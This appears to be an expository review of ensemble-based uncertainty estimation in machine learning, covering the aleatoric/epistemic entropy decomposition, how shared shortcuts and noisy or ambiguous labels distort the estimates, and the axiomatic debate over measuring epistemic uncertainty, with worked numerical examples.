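# Ambiguous Data, Conflicting Cues and Shared Shortcuts in Uncertainty Estimates

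## What do uncertainty estimates measure, and what is a shortcut?

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning concerned with how much to trust a given prediction. A model that reads X-rays will get some of them wrong, and a doctor who knew which predictions to doubt could look at those X-rays again. One common method is to train several models for the same task and compare their answers. Researchers usually take disagreement to mean that the models lack knowledge about that input, and agreement to mean that the prediction is safe. But models can also disagree because the training data contain contradictory labels, or because each model has learned to rely on a different feature of the input. And if all the models have learned the same misleading feature, they can confidently agree on a wrong answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

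### Probabilities and entropy

In classification, a learning algorithm receives training examples, each with an input (say, a photograph) and a label (the name of the animal in it), and produces a model that labels new inputs. Most modern classifiers output a probability for every possible label, such as 0.9 for "cow" and 0.1 for "camel". Training usually scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) explains that this is a sensible choice because, on average, no forecast scores better than the true probabilities. If annotators labelled half of a set of indistinguishable pictures "cow" and the other half "camel", the best-scoring output for any of these pictures is 0.5 for each label.

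A single number, the entropy, measures how spread out a forecast is:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over the labels c.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. For two labels, it is 1 bit when the probabilities are 50/50, about 0.47 bits when they are 90/10, and 0 when one label has all the probability. The formula depends only on the forecast, so a model that gives probability 1 to the wrong animal has zero entropy, just like one that gives probability 1 to the right animal.

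### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty about a label into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the true relation between input and label, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that relation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, and they have no comparable way to settle the coin toss.

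The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Two classes that overlap when the model has only one measurement may separate cleanly when it has a second, in which case the apparently irreducible noise was due to a missing feature. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) even call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. There is a separate dispute about how much of either part more data would remove.

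A single forecast cannot show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown, so that every degree of bias is equally likely. The probability of heads is one half for both coins, because the second coin's possible biases average to one half. To detect the ignorance, one needs to look at the separate hypotheses before averaging them, and an ensemble is a practical way to get several hypotheses.

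### Ensembles and the decomposition

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task whose predictions are compared or averaged. In the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, known as deep ensembles, several neural networks (five by default) are trained on the same data and their predicted probabilities are averaged. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order. They also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, which holds only about 63% of the distinct examples, and got worse results. In the standard version, then, the networks differ only because of randomness in training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates this randomness from the variation that would come from drawing a different data set, which is absent from an ensemble trained on one data set. Even so, according to Gillis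 and Trappenberg, independent benchmarks have made deep ensembles the de facto standard for uncertainty in deep learning.

The usual way to extract two kinds of uncertainty from an ensemble is an identity about entropies. Write p₁, …, p_M for the forecasts of the M members on one input, and p̄ for their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + measured disagreement.

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies is commonly called aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder epistemic uncertainty. "Measured disagreement" is a safer name for the remainder, because it is computed from the models' outputs and may or may not reflect gaps in what the models have learned. It is never negative, because averaging forecasts can only flatten them. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, write it in an equivalent form, as the average distance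 of the members' forecasts from the ensemble's average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is therefore zero exactly when all members output the same probabilities.

Measured disagreement is also a mutual information, the number of bits that one unknown reveals about another. Suppose someone picks a member at random and draws a label from its forecast. The disagreement is how much your uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if you learned which member was picked. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) arrived at this quantity in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* while studying how to choose which examples to have labelled. They wanted the input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Entropies over parameters are usually intractable,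 but mutual information is symmetric, so they could compute it from entropies over labels, which are easy to calculate. The highest-scoring inputs are those on which the average forecast is undecided while the individual parameter settings give confident forecasts.

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes the same quantity as how much the predictions would change if one knew which parameters were correct. This description assumes that the correct parameters are among those being compared. If every ensemble member is wrong in the same way, learning which one is "correct" changes no prediction, and the quantity is zero.

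### The arithmetic with two members

Two members and two labels are enough to see how the identity behaves.

If both members output 0.5 for cow and 0.5 for camel, the average is again 0.5 for each, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the aleatoric term is 1 bit and the measured disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

If one member instead gives probability 1 to cow and the other gives probability 1 to camel, the average is still fifty-fifty and the total is still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is 0. So the aleatoric term is 0, and the measured disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

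Finally, suppose both models give probability 1 to cow. Their average does too, so every entropy and both terms are 0. The result is the same whether the picture shows a cow or a camel, because the calculation doesn't use the true label.

The table adds two intermediate cases. All quantities after the first column are in bits.

| Probability of "cow" from each member | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric term | Measured disagreement |
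|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Three of the five rows have the same averaged forecast, fifty-fifty, so a user who saw only the average could not tell them apart. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the extremes to consulting several doctors, who might each be too unsure to make a diagnosis or might give flatly contradictory diagnoses. The right next step may differ between the two cases. If the doctors are unsure because the symptoms fit two diseases equally well, asking more doctors is unlikely to help, whereas a contradiction suggests that at least one doctor has missed something.

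The table also shows that disagreement is limited by the total. With two labels the total cannot exceed 1 bit, so a larger aleatoric term leaves less room for disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg give the general limit on measured disagreement as log₂ C bits for C labels. This arithmetic holds whether or not contradiction between confident members is the right way to picture ignorance, which is disputed.

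### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The rest depends on which cues the members have learned to use. A cue is a property of the input that can be used to predict the label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of recognising cars. The body of the car is one cue, and a highway in the background is another, because cars and highways often appear in the same pictures. If the car is in a living room, only the body still works as a cue.

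The best-known example in this literature comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. The service tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". The paper's main experiment used automatic wildlife cameras, each with a background that hardly changes between pictures. A classifier trained on images from some camera sites misclassified 19% of new images from those sites and 41% of images from other sites, although the animals were largely the same. The gap is consistent with the model having learned something about the scenery, though lighting and camera angle also differed between sites.

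Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. A data set contains labelled photographs of cows and camels, with most of the cows in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A network trained on it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

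Suppose now that every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, rather than just most of them. (With "most", the animal's shape keeps a small advantage, since the few cows on sand count against the background rule.) Shape and background then predict the label equally well, so nothing in the data favours shape, the rule we wanted. A model that uses either one makes no mistakes in training. It also makes none on held-out test pictures if they come from the same source, as they normally do.

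D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this situation underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they apply the term to any training procedure that can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and no grounds for preferring one. The predictor that training returns can then depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and they report that runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with different shortcuts.

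A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in training but fails under other conditions. In the example, the background is a shortcut and the shape is not. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), where they apply it to the decision rule built on such a cue. As a toy demonstration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three cues predicted the label in those images: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once stars and moons could appear in any corner.

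Shortcuts also occur in real applications and large networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, in part from a metal token on the scan, and did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of misleading correlation from the mistakes of one large vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) and tested 15 such models on them. The best reached 37.1% accuracy. In August 2026, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* still treated background shortcuts as an open problem for these models.

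### Three ways to get a cow wrong

Suppose now that a two-member ensemble has learned from the cow and camel pictures, and consider what the decomposition gives in different circumstances.

Data can be bad or unclear because annotators gave different labels to the same or indistinguishable pictures (contradictory labels), or because a picture shows a distant silhouette at dusk that could be either animal (an ambiguous input). If both members have learned the right frequencies, both output something near 0.5, so the aleatoric term is about 1 bit and measured disagreement is about 0. With limited data, these values may not hold because, as Wimmer and colleagues note, members may pick up different signals from contradictory examples.

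Next, suppose the labels are clean, and one member classifies by shape and the other by background. For a cow in a pasture, both cues indicate "cow", so both members output "cow" with probability 1 and measured disagreement is 0. For a cow on a beach, the shape-based member outputs "cow" and the background-based member outputs "camel", each with probability 1, so measured disagreement is 1 bit. The members use different rules on both pictures, but their outputs differ only when the cues conflict. The beach picture is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that the training data contained no pictures of its kind.

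If both members rely on the background, each assigns probability 1 to "camel" for the cow on the beach, so the aleatoric term and measured disagreement are both 0. A shared shortcut therefore gives low measured disagreement even though the ensemble is wrong. The ensemble produces the same two values for a cow in a pasture, which it classifies correctly. Epistemic uncertainty in the proper sense is high for the cow on the beach because neither member has learned the true relation between picture and label, but measured disagreement, which is usually called epistemic uncertainty, is 0.

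Wimmer and colleagues suggest in their discussion that shortcut learning could occur without any conflict if all members settle on the same shortcut-driven rule. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns more generally that members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that work on graph-structured data, where members kept agreeing under a shift in the inputs even as their errors grew. That experiment does not establish that a shortcut was the cause. It does rule out the simplest explanation, that training had produced the same network several times, because the members had different weights and still computed nearly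 the same function.

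## How do contradictory labels and ambiguous inputs show up in the estimates?

When the training data contain the same picture many times with different labels, the contradiction appears in the aleatoric term of the decomposition, as expected. Real data seldom repeat pictures this way, and depending on how people collect the labels and build the ensemble, the contradiction can instead appear as measured disagreement or in neither term.

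### Contradictory labels, ambiguous inputs and competing cues

Labels can contradict each other even when the picture is clear, for example because one annotator hit the wrong key. An input is ambiguous when it fits more than one label, such as a silhouette at dusk that could be either of two animals, however many people have labelled it. If a single annotator saw the silhouette and typed "cow", the data set contains an ambiguous input but no contradiction, and it gives the model no indication that the label was a guess.

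In the underspecified case, the pictures and labels are sound, but shape and background fit them equally well. One picture of a cow on sand would count against the background rule. Relabelling the old pictures wouldn't help, because the annotators would give the same labels. Pictures of cows on sand don't help with the silhouette, but labelling it repeatedly would show that people disagree about it.

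### Why an even split leads to a forecast of 0.5

Suppose the training set contains many copies of one picture, a fraction r of them labelled "cow", and a model gives "cow" probability q. Its average log loss on these copies is

L(q) = −r log₂ q − (1 − r) log₂(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is zero where r/q = (1 − r)/(1 − q), which happens only at q = r. With an even split, the best output is therefore 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit per picture. A model that outputs 0.9 has a loss of only 0.15 bits on the copies labelled "cow" but 3.32 bits on the others, for an average of 1.74 bits. Every member of the ensemble has the same best output, so if training succeeds, they all output 0.5 and the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric.

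The derivation doesn't depend on why the labels are split. If half of the annotators mislabelled a clear photograph of a cow, the aleatoric term would still be 1 bit, even though the true aleatoric uncertainty would be zero. The term measures how split the training labels are, which matches the true aleatoric uncertainty only if the labels follow the true relation between pictures and animals.

### The bound on disagreement

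Since the total is the sum of the two terms and cannot exceed log₂ K bits for K classes (the entropy of a completely flat forecast),

measured disagreement ≤ log₂ K − aleatoric term.

With ten classes, total entropy can reach 3.32 bits, so if the members' own entropies average 2 bits, disagreement cannot exceed 1.32 bits. If every member gives a flat forecast, disagreement is zero, even for an input unlike anything in the training data. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) calls this a major limitation of the method.

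The bound also means that noisy labels can hide a conflict between cues. With clean labels, the shape-based and background-based members disagreed by 1 bit about the cow on the beach. If a random 20% of the training labels are wrong, each member learns to give its preferred animal a probability of 0.8 instead of 1, so the forecasts for "cow" are 0.8 and 0.2. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but the aleatoric term is now 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits for disagreement. The disagreement term has fallen by almost three quarters, even though the two rules conflict as much as before.

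### How a contradiction becomes disagreement

The argument for 0.5 relied on exact copies, because no model can give one input two different outputs. In a real data set, each label usually belongs to a slightly different photograph. A flexible network can then memorise the labels, giving "cow" probability 1 for one dusk silhouette and "camel" probability 1 for the next, and its training loss falls to nearly zero. Its prediction for a new silhouette depends on which memorised example has more influence, and that can differ between random seeds. If the ensemble members confidently predict different labels, the estimates show up to 1 bit of disagreement and no aleatoric uncertainty.

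Resampling can have a similar effect even with exact copies. If a picture occurs twice in a large training set, once with each label, and each member trains on its own random resample, just under half of the members will train on only one of the two labels, so their training on that picture won't push their output toward 0.5.

Heiss and colleagues recommend reading such confident, conflicting members as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty. This reading fits the individual members, since each is wrong about how often silhouettes like this one turn out to be cows, but their average may still be exactly right. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the forecast, which is zero for a perfect forecast. In one of the paper's examples, each ensemble member is certain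 of a different class, while all classes are in fact equally likely. The members disagree as much as possible, but their averaged forecast is perfect, so epistemic uncertainty by this definition is zero.

Some researchers deliberately build ensembles whose members disagree where annotators do. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on each annotator's labels for a set of abusive conversations. If one annotator always labels a certain kind of joke as abuse and another never does, each copy can learn a consistent rule and apply it with confidence, and the two copies will contradict each other. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) found that uncertainty estimates from models of individual annotators correlate better with human disagreement than estimates from a model trained on the majority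 vote. But each separate model learns only from the examples its annotator labelled, so the models may also disagree because each has seen too little data.

Taking a majority vote before training removes the contradiction from both terms. If three of five annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the vote turns a 60/40 split into a plain "A", and log loss is then lowest at a forecast of 1 instead of 0.6. All members can reach that forecast, so the ensemble shows neither noise nor disagreement. This matters for reward models, which learn from human preferences to score the outputs of language models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several reward models trained on data in which annotators disagree. One learns from the majority label, another is a standard model trained without the vote, and a third predicts both a mean score and a spread around it.

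Other designs assign the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" differently. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) trains two ensembles. The first learns the data set's own labels and supplies the epistemic estimate. The second starts from the first one's weights, learns "soft" labels (probabilities derived from experts' annotations) and supplies the aleatoric estimate. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), a single language model answers several clarified versions of one question. Disagreement between these answers counts as aleatoric because the clarifications vary the reading of the question. One can therefore infer little about the source of uncertainty from disagreement without knowing what differs between the members.

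### Entanglement in image classifiers

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether the two terms carry different information in practice in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and twelve methods, including deep ensembles, that produce a range of forecasts for each picture. With every method, the two terms ranked the pictures similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 (identical rankings would give 1). On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

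Some of this correlation comes from the data. Ambiguous pictures are underrepresented in ImageNet, so a model also has less to learn from in those regions. This unavoidable part is estimated at 0.45 at most, though that figure was calculated with a different decomposition. For almost all methods, the estimates had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the spread of labels that several people had given each picture. A correlation of 1 was impossible because many pictures tied, and the highest achievable value is unknown.

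Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, take these results as evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be split exactly. (Kirchhof also worked on the benchmark.) They point out that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and also at predicting where annotators differ. They also expect some entanglement on theoretical grounds, because a model with little information about an input also has little information about how noisy its label is.

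de Jong and colleagues reject the step from correlation to failure. If the same pictures are both ambiguous and rare, then two accurate estimates should correlate. Their alternative is to change one source of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment they retrained the models on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change epistemic uncertainty and leave the aleatoric part alone. In the other they kept the pictures and randomly swapped between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should do the reverse. They then measured how closely each estimate followed the resulting loss of accuracy. The table gives their results for deep ensembles trained from scratch, with the sign dropped.

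| Estimate | Change to the training data | Ideal correlation with error | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured disagreement | Fewer examples | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Measured disagreement | More label noise | 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Aleatoric term | Fewer examples | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Aleatoric term | More label noise | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Measured disagreement performed well, especially on ImageNet, where it changed with the amount of data and hardly at all with the label noise. The aleatoric term changed with both. On CIFAR-10 it rose as the training set grew, when it should have stayed level. Overfitting would explain this. The researchers trained for proportionally more passes on small data sets, and networks that fit a small data set too closely tend to make overconfident, low-entropy predictions. If so, the aleatoric term understates the effect of contradictory labels when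 data are scarce.

The results were much worse for an ensemble of three networks that started from the same pretrained weights and were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Measured disagreement was small throughout, and each estimate's correlation with the source it should have ignored was at least 0.9. Since Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks for ImageNet, de Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain part of the difference between the benchmark's two data sets. The tests by de Jong and colleagues use averages over a data set, so an estimate could pass and still assign uncertainty to the wrong pictures. Their random swaps also spread contradictions over clear and unclear pictures alike, whereas real annotators tend to disagree about the unclear ones.

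### Ambiguous questions in language models

"Name an animal that lives in the desert" is a clear question with many right answers, while "When was that building constructed?" is underspecified because it doesn't say which building. Researchers would often call the uncertainty aleatoric in both cases under the traditional split, but the two questions shift uncertainty scores in opposite directions.

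*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) demonstrates this with 539 sets of matched questions. In each set, one version has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks a key detail. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked and edited them. The study applied 16 uncertainty scores to five language models. Most scores use the probability a model assigned to its answer, the agreement between several answers sampled from the same model, or both. The sampled answers play a role similar to ensemble members.

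The study measured how well each score identifies bad answers to discard, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the five models, every score did best on questions with one right answer. Semantic density, the best score on those questions, fell from 0.64 to 0.39 when several answers were acceptable, and to 0.43 when underspecified questions were mixed in with the single-answer ones.

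Uncertainty scores are too high when a question has several right answers. If a model divides its probability evenly among N valid answers, each gets 1/N, and the negative logarithm of that is log N. A model that knows ten desert animals and picks one at random therefore scores 3.3 bits of uncertainty, although any of the ten would be correct. A few scores did slightly better on these questions with two of the smaller models. The study suggests this may be because a small model knows only one of the valid answers and repeats it every time, which makes it look more certain than a model that knows several.

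Uncertainty scores are too low for underspecified questions. The models usually settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their scores were lower than for questions they got wrong. They asked for clarification 0% to 3.5% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt told them to reply in one sentence with only the answer, though it didn't tell them which interpretation to choose, such as which building a question meant. A smaller test with two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, showed the same decline in performance.

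Tomov and colleagues tested an ensemble of three different language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often disagreement among the models correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.85 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that they treated as having one answer each. It fell to about 0.50 and 0.60 on two sets of questions with several valid answers. Their theory explains the drop. If a question has only one right answer, a spread-out forecast must give that answer a low probability, so spread implies ignorance. But a spread-out forecast may be what the model should produce when several answers are right.

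These figures depend on how the true probability of each answer is defined. Tomov and colleagues estimated it from how often Wikipedia mentions the corresponding fact. For the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", this gave heat 35%, fuel 36% and oxygen 29%. A model that always says "oxygen" is always right, but by this standard it has high epistemic uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* avoids this problem by accepting any valid answer, and it also found that the scores get worse, so the decline doesn't depend on the Wikipedia counts.

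Underspecified questions also complicate an argument in *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), which tested whether language models can tell what an automatic verifier is able to check. Different models gave confident and opposite answers, and the paper argues that ambiguity cannot be the cause because it should make all the models unsure together. That would follow if the models had learned the true frequencies, but models that confidently adopt one interpretation of an unclear question could easily adopt different ones. The paper offers better evidence of unreliability when it reports that the same model reversed its answer after the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning.

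### Separating out the ambiguity

If the scores mix ambiguity with ignorance, estimating ambiguity separately may help. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) confirmed that uncertainty predicts errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They then trained a classifier to estimate how ambiguous a question is and used its output to choose between two error predictors, one for each kind of question. For Qwen3-14B, with semantic entropy (the spread of meanings among sampled answers) as the only uncertainty score, error-prediction performance on the same 0-to-1 scale rose from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA, a set of often ambiguous questions, and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA.

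One example asks how many levels there are in Pac-Man. Both 256 (all levels) and 21 (those before the difficulty stops rising) are valid answers. A predictor that used only semantic entropy gave a 73.8% chance of error, and a variant that accounted for ambiguity gave 0.0%. The ambiguity classifier barely separated this question, which it scored at 0.53, from a clear one about the number of lines in a sonnet, which it scored at 0.44.

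The gains were much smaller when the error predictor already had all six uncertainty scores the researchers considered, with increases from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA. The researchers also chose their settings using the same questions they reported results on, which may have inflated the results.

Ambiguity can also be detected inside the model before it answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, had a language model rewrite clear medical questions as vague ones, such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which gives no details about the patient. A linear classifier could use a model's internal activations to distinguish the clear versions from the vague ones. Their system uses this classifier to decide when to ask the user for details, and it improved accuracy by an average of 9.48% over the baselines across four models.

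Liu and colleagues define the uncertainty they detect as irreducible, but then reduce it by asking follow-up questions. Kirchhof and colleagues see this as a general problem with applying the old categories to conversations, where a follow-up question can make aleatoric uncertainty reducible. The classifier may also rely partly on a shortcut. Because a language model wrote all the vague questions, it may have learned to recognise the style of the rewriting as well as the missing information. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise this concern about a similar study that paired original questions with clarified versions.

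## Does a shortcut make models disagree?

Measured disagreement is greatest when each member of an ensemble predicts a different label with certainty. Researchers dispute whether uncertainty from lack of knowledge is also greatest in this case. Their answers affect how to interpret an experiment in which models trained with a shortcut contradicted each other almost completely.

### Two coins

Suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. The probability of heads is one half, as it is for the coin whose bias is completely unknown, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for both coins.

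Some researchers think of epistemic uncertainty as ignorance, which is greatest when every hypothesis is equally plausible. By that standard, you know more about the trick coin, since you have ruled out all but two of the possible biases. Others think of it as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, which makes the trick coin more uncertain because its two hypotheses contradict each other completely.

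The standard decomposition gives the trick coin the higher value, 1 bit, just as it does for two members that are certain of opposite labels. For the coin of unknown bias, the aleatoric term is the average entropy over all biases θ:

∫₀¹ H(θ) dθ = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits.

That leaves 0.28 bits of measured disagreement. An ensemble of five members that put the probability of heads at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has a similar amount, 0.26 bits.

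These values make sense as mutual information, because one toss of the trick coin reveals which kind it is, while one toss of the other coin reveals little about its bias. It is less clear that they measure ignorance. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that if epistemic uncertainty depends on the number of plausible models, a learner left with two hypotheses has almost none, even when the two predict opposite answers with certainty. They also describe a third school, which bases epistemic uncertainty on how far an input lies from the training data and gives it no fixed maximum or minimum.

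### The axioms and their problems

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argued in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that epistemic uncertainty should reflect ignorance. They proposed axioms that any measure of uncertainty should satisfy, one of which requires epistemic uncertainty to be greatest when all forecasts are equally plausible. Measured disagreement violates this axiom, as the two coins show, and they concluded that disagreement measures "divergence or conflict" more than ignorance.

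Another axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when all the forecasts shift by the same amount, and measured disagreement violates it too. If two members assign a label probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their measured disagreement is 0.03 bits. If they assign it 0.8 and 1, it is 0.11 bits, although the gap is still 0.2. Wimmer and colleagues reported 0.04 bits for forecasts spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bits for forecasts spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, but the second figure is too high. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives values equivalent to 0.039 and 0.043 bits, and direct integration agrees with them, so the violation in this example is small.

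Wimmer and colleagues also reported that measured disagreement violates a third axiom, under which epistemic uncertainty should not fall when forecasts spread out around the same average. This appears to be a mistake. Their example replaces two forecasts of 0.45 and 0.95 with forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, which changes the average from 0.7 to 0.5, and measured disagreement rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. Spreading forecasts around a fixed average always raises measured disagreement, because the entropy of the average stays the same while the members' average entropy falls. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that a closely related measure satisfies this axiom. With two labels, that measure is twice the measured disagreement.

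The spreading axiom also conflicts with the ignorance axiom. Replacing a coin of each possible bias θ with either a two-headed coin, with probability θ, or a two-tailed coin, with probability 1 − θ, turns the coin of unknown bias into the trick coin. The chance of heads stays the same for every θ, so the replacement only spreads the forecasts out. If spreading always increases epistemic uncertainty, the trick coin must have more of it than the coin of unknown bias, which contradicts the ignorance axiom. The two axioms are compatible only if spreading can leave the uncertainty unchanged, in which case both coins must have the maximum epistemic uncertainty.

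Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an older measure that does behave this way. For each of two labels, it calculates how plausible it is that the label has full support, then takes the smaller value. Both coins get the maximum because "always heads" and "always tails" are fully plausible for each coin.

Sale and Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, used a different axiom in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023). Among states with no aleatoric uncertainty, it requires epistemic uncertainty to be greatest when the hypotheses are equally likely and each give a different label probability 1. Only total uncertainty must be maximal when every forecast is equally plausible. The paper's proposed measure satisfies its axioms and is based on the average distance between the forecasts and the best single forecast.

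The table applies four measures to the two coins. They use different scales, so only the values within a row are comparable.

| Measure of epistemic uncertainty | Coin of unknown bias | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Measured disagreement (bits) | 0.28 | 1 |
| Variance of the forecasts, summed over labels | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Average distance from the best single forecast | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Plausibility of opposite answers | 1 | 1 |

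None of these measures gives the coin of unknown bias the higher value.

### Are the axioms just modelling choices?

Alamri and colleagues argue that such axioms are constraints on modelling choices and that no measure has to satisfy all of them. They start from the loss function used to score forecasts, which determines how to measure the distance between each member's forecast and the average. Log loss leads to measured disagreement, and squared loss leads to variance. When two-label forecasts are close to their average μ, the log-loss version is approximately

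variance / (2μ(1 − μ)),

in units of 1.44 bits. The denominator shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1, so a given spread counts for more among confident members. Squared loss has no such factor. Alamri and colleagues prove that a shift never changes disagreement only if the loss has this quadratic form, so anyone who adopts the shift axiom has in effect chosen squared loss. That choice has a cost. Under log loss, there is no limit to the penalty for a model that expects something which practically never happens, while under squared loss the penalty is bounded.

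Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give a practical reason to reject the shift axiom. The variance of a label's probability cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average probability, so for a rare disease with μ = 0.01 it stays below 0.01 however much the members disagree. They divide the variance by 2μ to correct for this. In a test on photographs of diabetic eye disease, where the model could refer uncertain cases to a doctor, their score for the severe grades lowered a summary measure of missed severe cases by 56.2% compared with variance.

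The reply is less convincing on the ignorance axiom. Alamri and colleagues explain that most forecasts for the coin of unknown bias lie fairly close to the average, while both forecasts for the trick coin lie as far from it as possible. This correctly describes measured disagreement, but someone who equates uncertainty with ignorance can accept the description and still want a different measure. A different loss wouldn't help them, because the argument about spreading applies to every loss for which the true probabilities are the unique best forecast, so the trick coin always has the higher measured disagreement.

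The choice of formula may matter little in practice. Sale, Hofman and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of clothing and tested whether each measure gave higher values to handwritten digits. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, measured disagreement scored 0.895 and variance scored 0.882. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on house numbers, the scores were 0.760 and 0.761.

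A more serious practical problem is that the networks in an ensemble can learn very little and still mostly agree. When Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles on small fractions of two image collections, measured disagreement was often low even though the networks performed poorly. De Jong and colleagues found a close correlation between measured disagreement and the error due to scarce data. The two findings are compatible because an estimate can change with the amount of data and still be too low throughout.

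In the coin dispute, we also assume that confident hypotheses are well-founded. You can only believe that a coin has two identical sides if evidence has ruled out an ordinary coin. But a neural network can make a confident prediction for an input unlike anything in its training data, so two networks may confidently contradict each other without any evidence that rules out the alternatives.

### Coloured digits

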